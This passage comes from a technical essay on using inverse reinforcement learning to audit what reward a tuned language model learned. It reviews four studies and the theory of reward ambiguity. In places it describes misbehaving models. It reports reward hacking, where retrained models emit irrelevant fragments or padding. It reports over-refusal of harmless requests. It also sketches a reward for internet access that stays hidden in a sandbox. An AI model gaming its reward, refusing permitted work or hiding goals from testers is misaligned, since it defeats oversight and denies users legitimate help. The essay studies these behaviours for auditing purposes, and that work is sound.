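$$\pi_0 \exp\left(\log \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\right) = \pi_1$$

So $\pi_1$ is exactly optimal for this reward, however the model was produced. If random noise added to the untuned model's weights happened to shift the probabilities of A and B from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2, the formula would give the same gap of 0.139. Swapping the two models in the formula makes the untuned model exactly optimal for the opposite reward.

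Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that the identity applies to any fine-tuned model. They add the log ratio between a small tuned model and its untuned version to the log probabilities of a much larger untuned model. The combination behaves roughly like a tuned version of the large model. Averaged over three model families, it achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that comes from replacing the small tuned model with a large tuned one.

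Two of those families were tuned without reinforcement learning. Vicuna, for example, is a version of Meta's Llama trained to imitate conversations that users had with ChatGPT. Mitchell and colleagues still computed an "implicit reward" for it. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) likewise treats models trained by imitation as having implicitly learned a reward from their data. The log ratio usefully describes how tuning changed a model. But it is guaranteed to fit the model perfectly, so the fit is not evidence that the model pursues that reward or any other goal.

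### Rewards for single tokens

At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, note that this has the same form as the best policy in maximum causal entropy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

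Here $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next token. If we read the logits as the action values $Q$, the formula gives the model's probabilities at a sampling temperature of $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always optimal for some token-by-token reward. The same guarantee holds for whole answers, and both are equally weak evidence of a goal.

For a tuned model and its reference model, they derive an identity for each token, where $s'$ is the text after adding the token:

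$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

A token's log ratio combines its own reward with the change in how much reward the model can expect later. Suppose answer A to a question about Australia's capital is "Canberra" and B is "Sydney", each followed by a token that ends the answer. Training gives a reward of 0.139 when a "Canberra" answer ends, and nothing otherwise. The log ratio times $\beta$ is 0.047 for "Canberra", even though the reward comes only at the next token. It is 0 for the token that ends the answer, because the model had no other option by then and tuning could not change that token's probability. These two values add up to 0.047 for the whole answer, as before.

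A high score on a token therefore shows that the token improved the expected outcome, not that training rewarded it directly. Such scores can still help locate errors. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to tune a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from \$38,000 to \$250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The token scores identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. The paper shows this on only a few examples and doesn't measure how often it happens.

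The sign of a log ratio means little because the log ratio, averaged over the reference model's own answers, is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often train the reference model on the answers people preferred, so DPO can make even those answers less likely while increasing their probability relative to the rejected ones.

Some researchers go further and read a reward from one model, without a reference model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, look for such a reward inside ordinary language models. *LC-ERD* (2026) restates the argument: training a model to predict the next token has the same solutions as a form of IRL on the training text, so the logits are action values. Without discounting, the reward for a token is then

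$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s')$$

Adding the same number to every logit in a state changes $Q$, $V$ and the rewards, but not the model's probabilities. The resulting rewards differ only by shaping, so they all lead to the same best behaviour, but the size of any one token's reward is partly arbitrary.

The argument also depends on the training text coming from near-optimal experts, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes clear. Internet text doesn't meet this condition. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model that predicted people's writing perfectly would give the misconception and the truth equal probability, so its logits would also give them equal value.

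The assumption is easier to defend for supervised fine-tuning, where developers train a model to imitate chosen examples. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that this kind of training is a special case of inverse Q-learning, an IRL method. They extract a reward for each token by comparing the model with a baseline, then improve the model further by training it on that reward.

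Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build the reward into imitation from the start. Their training loss for each token in the examples is

$$\lambda\left(v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma v(s')\right)^2 - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The last term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The expression in brackets is the reward implied by the model's probabilities and values, divided by $\lambda$, so the squared term penalizes large rewards. The values $v$ come from the logits. Adding the same number to all the logits in a state changes the loss only when $\lambda$ is above zero. Training then favors some rewards over others that fit the text equally well. An auditor can't learn anything about the writers of the text from which of these rewards it favors, because that depends on the choice of loss.

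### Estimating the reward from samples

An outside observer may be able to collect a model's answers but not see their probabilities. Three recent methods estimate a reward from the answers alone. All three collect answers to the same prompts from the tuned model and the reference model, then train a scoring function to rate the tuned model's answers higher.

The contrastive method of Beigi and colleagues makes it easiest to see what such a score measures. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the tuned model and four from the reference model, and trains a network to pick out the tuned one. The network gives each candidate $y_i$ a score $f$, which determines the probability of choosing it:

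$$P(\text{the tuned model wrote } y_i) = \frac{\exp f(x,y_i)}{\sum_j \exp f(x,y_j)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the correct probability is proportional to $\pi(y_i \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the score therefore approaches the log of this ratio plus a number that depends only on the prompt. In the earlier example, if one candidate is A and the other is B, the probability that the tuned model wrote A is 0.8. This corresponds to a score gap of 1.39, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the reward gap of 0.139. The training labels record only which model wrote each answer, so the method needs no rewards or human judgements to train the network.

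Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use Bayesian logistic regression. They treat the whole answer as one action, describe it by a list of features $\phi(y)$ from a fixed language model, and score it with a weighted sum, $\theta^\top \phi(y)$. The weights start with a normal prior centred on zero. For each pair, with $y^+$ from the tuned model and $y^-$ from the reference model, the likelihood is

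$$\sigma\left(\alpha\, \theta^\top\left(\phi(y^+) - \phi(y^-)\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. This is the Bradley–Terry formula for human preferences, but no person has compared the answers. The method counts the tuned model's answer as the preferred one because the tuned model wrote it. With two candidates, the contrastive formula reduces to the same logistic function, so this method also estimates the log ratio, as closely as a weighted sum of features can.

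The exact posterior is hard to calculate, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a separate normal distribution for each weight. They split the pairs into rounds and use the result of each round as the prior for the next. They interpret a narrowing distribution as a reduction in reward ambiguity. More precisely, it means that the method has become more certain which weights best separate the two models' texts. It could become just as certain about a model altered at random, as long as the alteration changed the text in a consistent way.

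Joselowitz and colleagues use a maximum-margin method. They add a linear layer to the untuned model, which turns its internal representation of an answer into a single score. If $m$ is the tuned answer's score minus the reference answer's, the loss is $-m$ when $m$ is positive and $-2m$ when it is negative. Pairs in which the reference answer scores higher therefore count double when the weights are updated. Doubling the weights doubles the loss, so if the total loss is already negative, larger weights lower it further. The loss alone therefore doesn't set a scale for the reward, but the algorithm as written in the paper limits the length of the weight vector to 1. If wrongly ordered pairs didn't count double, the best weight vector of a fixed length would point from the average representation of the reference answers to that of the tuned answers.

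Each pair matches a non-toxic answer from the tuned model with a toxic one from the reference model, so the layer can succeed by detecting either toxicity or the tuned model's style. An auditor who didn't already suspect that the tuning was about toxicity wouldn't know to sort the answers this way.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge reward ambiguity and aim only for a reward that explains how tuning changed the model's behaviour. Recognising the tuned model's text is enough for that, but any consistent difference between the two sets of answers can help identify it. If tuning led the model to end its answers with an offer of further help, all three methods could give that phrase a high score, even if the training reward never favoured it. The observer can also create differences by accident. Sampling the tuned model at a lower temperature, or letting it write longer answers, would change the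 recovered reward even though the model stayed the same.

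## What have the experiments on language models recovered?

Four studies have tried to recover the reward used to tune a language model. Three come from one group at Imperial College London: the first study, by Joselowitz and colleagues; *The Alignment Auditor*, by Bou and colleagues; and *Learning from Failures*, by Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025). Beigi and colleagues carried out the fourth independently. In each study, the researchers tuned a language model on a reward model they had chosen, ran IRL on the answers and compared the result with that reward model.

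| Study | Language models | Training reward | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Pythia, 70M and 410M | Non-toxic text | 84.15% and 88.52% of test sentences sorted correctly |
| Bou and colleagues | Seven models, 70M to 8B | Non-toxic text; helpfulness | 75% to 77% of pairs in the right order for toxicity, 73% for helpfulness |
| Patel and colleagues | Four models, 135M to 410M | Non-toxic text | STARC distance of 0.63 to 0.85 |
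| Beigi and colleagues | Mainly Llama-2-7B | Five models of human preferences | Rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 |

The sizes count parameters, the adjustable weights in a network, in millions (M) or billions (B).

### Detecting toxicity and recovering a reward

Joselowitz and colleagues tuned two small models, with 70M and 410M parameters, to write less toxic text. To fit the recovered reward, they drew batches of 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500. They then used the reward to classify 500 other sentences as toxic or non-toxic. Its accuracy was 84.15% for the 70M model and 88.52% for the 410M model.

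These scores measure how well the recovered rewards detect toxicity, not how closely they match the training reward. By the end of fitting, both recovered rewards agreed with the toxicity labels slightly more often than the training reward did, whereas an exact copy of the training reward would have scored the same as the original.

In a simpler experiment in the same paper, Joselowitz and colleagues tuned a model to complete short sentences with non-toxic adjectives, such as "productive" instead of "horrible". Here too, the recovered reward was better at classifying outputs than at ranking them as the true reward did. Its precision was 0.75 and its recall was 0.90, but its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40.

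The researchers had sorted the pairs by toxicity, so the method could learn to detect toxicity even if tuning had hardly changed the model.

The results for the larger model suggest that this may have happened. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, tuning cut the smaller model's rate of toxic answers from 12.4% to 6.7%, but the larger model's rate fell only from 23.7% to 22.2%. If IRL were detecting the effect of tuning, it should have recovered a less accurate reward from the larger model, but it recovered a more accurate one. The larger model's internal representations, which the method uses as features, may have separated toxic from non-toxic text better even before tuning.

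When RLHF had gone badly, accuracy for the 70M model fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Joselowitz and colleagues conclude that IRL can help diagnose faulty RLHF. But they explain that the text in these runs often mixed toxic and non-toxic elements, which left the method without a clear contrast to learn from. An auditor would also need labelled sentences to discover that the accuracy was low.

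Bou and colleagues report pairwise accuracy, which doesn't depend on toxicity labels. It measures how often the recovered reward ranks the tuned model's answer above the untuned model's answer to the same prompt, so guessing would score 0.5. For toxicity, it was 0.752 with Llama-3.2-1B and 0.773 with Llama-3.1-8B. For helpfulness, it was 0.725 and 0.729, so using a model about eight times as large made almost no difference.

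These figures look low, but even the true reward couldn't score 100%, because the two models sometimes write equally good answers. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the tuned model writes A 80% of the time and the reference model writes A 50% of the time. The possible pairs are:

- the tuned model writes A and the reference model writes B (40% of pairs)
- the tuned model writes B and the reference model writes A (10%)
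- both models write the same answer (50%).

The true reward favours A, so it ranks the first group correctly and the second group incorrectly. With ties broken at random, its pairwise accuracy is 65%. A score of 0.73 could therefore mean that IRL missed much of the reward, or that the tuning changed the model only slightly. Someone who can run both models could find the best possible score by ranking each pair by its log ratio.

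The helpfulness result is still worse than the toxicity one on another measure. Bou and colleagues also scored single answers and calculated how often a good answer scored higher than a bad one. For toxicity, this rose from 83% with the 1B model to 92% with the 8B model, while for helpfulness it was 70% with both. Toxicity often shows in individual words, so it may be an unusually easy reward to recover.

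Bou and colleagues describe the predicted probabilities for pairs as well calibrated, but the published figures are inconsistent. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. When a reward ranks a pair wrongly, it gives the correct order a probability below 0.5, so the squared error is above 0.25. With Llama-3.2-1B, 24.8% of the toxicity pairs were in the wrong order, so the Brier score should be at least 0.062, but the published score is 0.053. The probabilities used for the Brier score therefore can't be the ones that produced the rankings, perhaps because the researchers rescaled them afterwards.

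### Many rewards with the same score

Joselowitz and colleagues saved the recovered reward function after each of 60 passes through the training procedure. They compared eight that had F1 scores above 0.80 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). Some gave large positive rewards to non-toxic sentences, while others gave large negative rewards to toxic ones.

They see this variety as a strength because developers can choose the reward that suits their purpose. This helps when training a new model, but an auditor wants to know which reward explains the existing one, and the F1 score isn't enough to determine that.

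Some of the differences don't matter, however. A reward of 10 for non-toxic answers and 0 for toxic ones leads to the same tuned model as a reward of 0 and −10, because adding the same constant to the reward for every answer doesn't affect tuning. So "rewards politeness" and "punishes toxicity" can describe the same incentive. The 60 rewards came from successive stages of one run, so fits from different starting points might have varied more.

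Bou and colleagues try to measure the ambiguity and reduce it. They summarise the remaining uncertainty with the log-determinant, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the $i$-th of the reward's $d$ weights:

$$\log\det \Sigma = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \log \sigma_i^2$$

A lower number means narrower distributions. For Llama-3.2-1B, the number was −196 after one round of fitting and −897 after five successive rounds. Bou and colleagues take this as evidence that sequential updating removes ambiguity.

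But splitting the data into rounds can't do that by itself. If $D_1$ to $D_5$ are the five parts of the data, exact Bayesian updating gives

$$p(\theta \mid D_1, \dots, D_5) \propto p(\theta)\, p(D_1 \mid \theta)\, p(D_2 \mid \theta) \cdots p(D_5 \mid \theta)$$

The observer gets the same result by multiplying these terms all at once or one at a time, so something else must have changed between the two runs.

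The distributions may have narrowed because the five-round run used more data. The appendix doesn't give the number of pairs in the single-round run, but elsewhere in the paper "single-round inference" refers to the first of the five rounds, which used a fifth of the pairs. If the same is true here, the five-round run used five times as much data.

The other possible explanation for the gap between −196 and −897 is the fitting procedure. Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior with 3,000 optimisation steps per round, so the five-round version had 15,000 steps and the single-round version had 3,000. If the single round had all the data, the gap would come from the approximation and not from new information about the reward.

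As the posterior narrowed, pairwise accuracy fell from 0.760 with one round to 0.752 with five, while the score for separating single toxic texts from non-toxic ones rose from 0.795 to 0.832.

The log-determinant also makes the change look larger than it is, because it adds up small changes across all the weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, so the reward has 2,048 weights. A fall of 701 in the log-determinant means the typical variance fell by 29% and the typical standard deviation by 16%.

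For the same reason, log-determinants from models of different sizes aren't comparable. Bou and colleagues cite the 8B model's log-determinant of −1,285 as a sign that its reward is easier to identify than the 1B model's. But the 8B model has 4,096 weights, so its average per weight is −0.31, less negative than the 1B model's −0.44.

### Learning from failures

Patel and colleagues take a different approach to ambiguity. They argue that IRL learns most from the hardest pairs. Their method, failure-aware IRL, gives extra weight to "failures", which are pairs where the recovered reward scores the tuned model's answer lower than the untuned model's, or only slightly higher.

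In the maximum-margin version, let $\Delta$ be the tuned answer's score minus the untuned answer's score. The loss for an ordinary pair is

$$\max(0,\; M - \Delta)$$

This is zero once the tuned answer wins by at least $M$. For failures, the method replaces $M$ with a larger margin. A second scoring component, which learns only from the failures, adds a correction to the main reward. The method first treats the hardest 20% of pairs as failures, then reduces that share to zero over 100 rounds. The maximum-entropy version similarly gives failures more weight.

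An auditor can look for failures using only the recovered reward's scores, or can also use correct toxicity labels to find sentences that the reward misclassifies. The second method works only if the auditor has already decided to check for toxicity.

Patel and colleagues tested the method on 20,000 pairs for each model family. The table gives their results for Pythia-410M. Their version of the STARC distance shifts and rescales the recovered and true scores to a common standard, then adds up the differences. The distance is 0 for identical scores, 2 for opposite scores, and about 1.4 for two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores.

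| Method | F1 (higher is better) | STARC distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum margin, failures found with labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum margin, failures found without labels | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

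Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels achieves the lowest STARC distance. But in their table, both versions without labels were further from the true reward than ordinary IRL, and only the versions with labels were closer.

The version with the best F1 score had the second-worst distance. This is the clearest evidence in the four studies that a recovered reward can get better at detecting toxicity while becoming a worse copy of the training reward.

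Patel and colleagues also offer a proof that failures reduce ambiguity. Each pair rules out the rewards that don't score the tuned answer high enough, and a larger margin rules out more of them, so fewer candidates remain. This step is correct, but they then conclude that the distance to the true reward can't increase. That doesn't follow for the reward the algorithm returns, because having fewer candidates doesn't help if the true reward has been ruled out.

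The example with answers A and B shows how this can happen. In 10% of pairs, the tuned model writes B and the reference model writes A. The true reward is higher for A, so it ranks these pairs "wrongly". Failure-aware IRL would treat them as failures and require B's reward to exceed A's by an even larger margin, which is impossible for the true reward however it is scaled. Because a tuned model's choices are partly random, some of its failures are due to chance.

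The same proof implies that results vary no more between runs when the method finds failures without labels than with labels. But the reported spread in the STARC distance grew without labels, from 0.002 to 0.037 for maximum margin and from 0.003 to 0.011 for maximum entropy.

When Patel and colleagues used few pairs in which the untuned model's answer was toxic and the tuned model's was not, every method recovered the reward less accurately, and failure-aware IRL sometimes did worse than ordinary IRL.

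### Retraining on the recovered reward

All four teams also trained a new model on the recovered reward. In Joselowitz and colleagues' study, the new 70M model gave toxic answers to 6.2% of the difficult prompts, compared with 6.7% for the model trained on the true reward. Patel and colleagues reduced toxicity to about 6% with a failure-aware reward, 9% with an ordinary IRL reward and 4% with the true reward.

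Bou and colleagues found a case where retraining exposed a bad reward. When they trained a model on the reward from the first of their five rounds, it learned to answer provocative prompts with fragments such as "Edit. And", which contained no toxic words but had nothing to do with the prompt. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. Models trained on the rewards from later rounds wrote fluent, relevant text.

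Retraining can therefore reveal errors that ranking existing answers misses, because the new model produces answers that neither of the original models would have written. But someone still has to recognise the bad behaviour. Nonsense is easy to spot, but slight differences in how the new model behaves in rare situations could go unnoticed.

The most thorough retraining test comes from Beigi and colleagues. They tuned Llama-2-7B on five reward models in turn and recovered a reward from each resulting model, using about 50,000 prompts. The rank correlations between the recovered and true rewards average 0.865. The abstract gives only the highest, 0.89. The lowest, 0.81, was for ArmoRM-8B, a reward model that combines several objectives.

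They then trained new models on the recovered rewards and asked GPT-4 to compare their answers with those of the original tuned models. The new models won between 45.8% and 49.2% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean that the judge had no overall preference. Other results put this in context:

| Model | KL divergence from the tuned model | True reward | Win rate against the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
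| Untuned model | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Trained to imitate the tuned model's answers | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Trained with DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Tuned model | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

The model trained on the recovered reward achieved 94% of the original improvement in true reward, though models that earn similar rewards can still write differently. Beigi and colleagues also cite its low KL divergence from the tuned model as evidence that the two closely match. But the untuned model's divergence was only 0.046, and retraining reduced it by about half.

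DPO did slightly better on every measure, using the same kind of data with the tuned model's answers marked as preferred. Copying the tuned model's behaviour therefore doesn't require recovering a separate reward, and a successful copy isn't strong evidence that a recovered reward is correct. Beigi and colleagues wanted a reward network whose internals they could examine, and weren't trying to beat DPO.

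### Looking for reward hacking

To take the reward apart, Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Their reward network's last step is a weighted sum, so they can write the recovered reward approximately as

$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c$$

Here $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is for an answer, $\omega_i$ is how much that feature adds to the reward, and $c$ is a constant. An auditor can then see which features gave an answer its high score.

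Beigi and colleagues then looked for the features responsible for reward hacking. They collected answers that scored well for bad reasons, such as needless length, and picked out the features that added to the reward on these answers by at least two standard deviations more than usual. For length, they found 22 features, which GPT-4o gave labels such as restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. For excessive caution, they found 19, including stock refusals and hedging.

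The total contribution of these features also helped to identify other hacked answers. Given one hacked and one normal answer, it ranked the hacked one higher 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of hacking. For answers that were too long, a simple rule based on length did so 79% of the time.

The researchers then tuned the model again with a penalty on the suspect features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is the most practical result in the four studies, and the method doesn't require the recovered reward to be exactly right.

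But the method needs between about 100 and 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking. These examples direct it to the patterns, although Beigi and colleagues describe it as finding them without being told what to look for. They acknowledge in their limitations that this makes unexpected forms of hacking harder to find. An auditor who suspects that a model writes too much can use the method to find out how, but without knowing what is wrong, the auditor has no examples to start from.

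Bou and colleagues tested a warning signal that needs no such examples. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked whether the recovered reward became more uncertain about the answers. Uncertainty was higher for an answer to an altered prompt than for an answer to an unaltered one between 86% and 88% of the time. A toxicity classifier's score distinguished the two little better than chance.

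They also found a correlation of 0.989 between this uncertainty and how far an answer was from the training data. They interpret it as a sign that the method can recognise where its reward is unreliable. But the correlation follows almost directly from the formula for the variance of the reward:

$$\text{Var}[R(y)] = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, \phi_i(y)^2$$

Bou and colleagues standardise the features $\phi_i$ to average zero in the training data, so the reward has a higher variance for answers further from that average. This would be true even before training on any pairs, when all the $\sigma_i$ are equal. High variance can flag unusual text, but low variance on ordinary text doesn't show that the reward is correct there.

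### Agents that take many steps

These four studies mostly deal with single answers to single prompts. Language models now also work as agents that take many actions in a row, and there is very little evidence on whether IRL can recover their objectives in that setting. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the only published study that applies IRL to such an agent to learn about its preferences.

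Their agent was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It moved around a 9×9 grid in which it had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid as text, reasoned about it and chose one of four directions. The researchers recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions, then fitted a value $g$ to each state so that

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp g(s_a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp g(s_{a'})}$$

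Here $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. The value $g$ is a weighted sum of features taken from the model's internal activity in that state. Okcu and colleagues call this method one-step IRL because it compares only the next states.

The fitted values predicted 45.2% of held-out actions when the features came from the end of the model's reasoning and 29.2% when they came from before the reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. Okcu and colleagues also applied the method to the actions of an optimal planner in the same grid, which were much easier to predict.

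A plain description of the task may explain the agent's behaviour better than IRL did. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on similar grids in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model reached the goal every time, and 98.7% of its actions were optimal. If it did nearly as well in Okcu and colleagues' grid, the description "get the key, open the door and go to the goal" would predict its actions far better than the fitted values did.

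One-step IRL also recovers a state's value rather than its reward. A high value for picking up the key could mean the agent wants the key, or only that it needs the key to get through the door. Okcu and colleagues used a single layout in which the agent always needed the key, so its behaviour was consistent with both explanations.

Arghal and colleagues varied the layout of the grid in which they tested a language model agent. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected that key in 67% of runs. It may have a weak preference for keys, or it may mistakenly believe that they are useful. Arghal and colleagues compared the agent with an optimal policy instead of using IRL, because they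 doubted that a language model agent would meet the assumptions needed to identify its goal from behaviour.

Okcu and colleagues use their fitted values to measure how far the agent's actions depart from its preferences. They use the agent's internal activity to estimate where it believes it is, then calculate how much value its action loses compared with the best action under that belief. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after. But the fitted values predicted fewer than half of the agent's actions, so some of this loss may come from errors in those values rather than from the agent failing to act on its preferences.

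Four other papers from 2026 use IRL to train language models. *rePIRL* learns a reward for each step of a model's reasoning and uses it to train models further. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* infers rewards from the recorded actions of business agents to improve them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses artificial examples of arithmetic done with software tools, and *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* learns from human demonstrations. These projects judge a reward by whether it produces a better model, so they don't need to establish an existing model's objective.

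Published work on larger models is just as limited. The largest model in the four tuning studies has 8 billion parameters, and Okcu and colleagues' agent has about 20 billion. No published study appears to have used IRL to audit a leading commercial model.

### A known reward as the target

In each of the four tuning studies, the training reward gave every answer a single number, but commercial models often go through several stages of training with different rewards, so there may be no single reward to recover. The studies also tried to recover the training reward rather than the model's internal goal, which can differ from it, as in the corridor example. A model tuned against toxicity might have learned only to avoid a list of offensive words, yet an IRL method that returned the toxicity reward would still be scored as fully successful.

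## Which different reward functions explain the same behaviour?

Too little data is only one source of reward ambiguity. Many reward functions would still fit even if an observer knew the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in states it has never visited, and knew exactly how the agent turns rewards into actions.

The simplest reward function that explains any behaviour is a constant, provided the episode never ends. All policies then earn the same return, so all of them are optimal. Ng and Russell noted this in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they characterised the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. If the agent can end the episode, a nonzero constant does affect behaviour. In the five-cell corridor, a reward of 1 for every step would keep the agent away from the door forever, while a reward of zero would still make every policy optimal.

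Ng and Russell chose among the rewards that fit the same behaviour by preferring simple ones. They added a penalty that encourages the reward to be non-zero in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. This gives the observer a single answer, but the rejected rewards fit the behaviour just as well.

### Scaling and shaping

Multiplying a reward by a positive number changes how much an agent earns, but not which policies earn more than others.

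Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, with 0 for states that end the episode. The shaped reward is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole path, all of these terms cancel except one:

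$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't choose its starting state $s_0$, so shaping changes the return of every plan by the same amount. For the same reason, it lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the differences between those values stay the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove the same for the values of a maximum-causal-entropy agent.

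Shaping was originally a tool for developers, who add such bonuses to help an agent learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that scaling and shaping always preserve the optimal policy. Without knowing more about the environment, a developer can't be sure that any other change will preserve it.

For example, suppose an agent starts at A, can move to B, and can then leave B for an exit that ends the episode. Leaving earns a reward of 1, and every other action, including staying in place, earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9. We then add shaping with a potential of 10 at B and 0 elsewhere. The table shows each action's reward and its value if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

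| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original value | Shaped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stay at B | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | −9.1 |
| Leave B | 1 | −9 | 1 | −9 |

An agent with the shaped rewards leaves B at the first opportunity, although the rewards alone make B look like the goal, since arriving there gives 9 and leaving gives −9. The agent leaves because staying forever would give −1 per step, or −10 in total after discounting. Under both the original and the shaped rewards, leaving immediately is better by 0.1 than staying one step and then leaving, so even a noisy agent would make the same mistakes equally often. A potential of −10 would make B look like an obstacle instead, since arriving would give −9 and leaving would give 11.

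Shaping can also change how people would describe a goal. In the corridor, shaping with a potential of 10/9 in cells 1 to 4 turns a reward of 1 for entering cell 5 into a penalty of 1/9 for every step, including the last. "The agent wants to reach the door" and "the agent wants the walk to be over" therefore predict the same behaviour there. A preference for rewards with few non-zero values would favour the first description, even if the agent was avoiding the penalty.

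Rewards computed from language models have the same ambiguity. The number an observer can't recover for each prompt is the negative of a potential. The score for a single token is a shaped reward whose potential is the expected future reward.

An observer can remove shaping by converting rewards to a standard form, as the STARC measures do. If the conversion uses the policy of always moving on, the original and shaped rewards in the table give the same result: 0 for moving to B, 0 for leaving B, −0.09 for staying at A and −0.1 for staying at B. Shaping can't change these numbers, but they show only how much reward the agent loses by each mistake and don't identify either the exit or B as the goal.

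### Redistribution over next states

When an action can lead to several next states, behaviour may not reveal how its reward is divided among them. Skalse and colleagues call a change in this division $S'$-redistribution. Two rewards differ by redistribution if each action has the same expected reward under both, in every state:

$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R_1(s,a,s') - R_2(s,a,s')\bigr) = 0$$

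Here $\tau$ is the transition function, so $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Suppose an action leads to G or H with equal probability. One agent gets a reward of 1 in either case, while another gets 2 for G and 0 for H. Both can instead take a safe option worth 0.5. Later, the environment changes so that the action always leads to H.

| Environment | Rewards of 1 for G and 1 for H | Rewards of 2 for G and 0 for H |
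|---|---|---|
| G or H with equal chance | Expects 1 and takes the action | Expects 1 and takes the action |
| Always H | Expects 1 and takes the action | Expects 0 and takes the safe option |

No amount of observation in the original environment could have distinguished these agents. But they differ in an important way, since only one is indifferent between G and H.

Redistribution also includes any change to the reward for a transition that has a probability of zero. Suppose developers test an agent in a sandbox where every attempt to connect to the internet fails. The reward for a successful connection could be a million or minus a million without affecting what the agent does in the sandbox. If the developers later allow connections, that reward could determine the agent's behaviour.

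When a language model writes text, the transitions are deterministic, so redistribution can change rewards only for impossible transitions. But if the model uses a tool or waits for a user's reply, several next states may be possible, and the ambiguity between G and H reappears.

An observer could rule out redistribution by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action. In the example, both agents would then seem to get a reward of 1 for the action, wherever it led. The observer would have a single answer, but would wrongly predict that the agent with rewards of 2 and 0 would keep taking the action after the change.

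### What each behavioural model leaves open

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of this ambiguity about the reward remains under each behavioural model, and Skalse and Abate extended the analysis in their 2024 paper.

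| Behavioural model | Rewards that fit the same policy | What the observer can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality, with $\beta$ known | Those that differ by shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum causal entropy, with $\alpha$ known | Those that differ by shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Perfect optimality, with all tied actions visible | Those with the same optimal actions in every state | The optimal policies |

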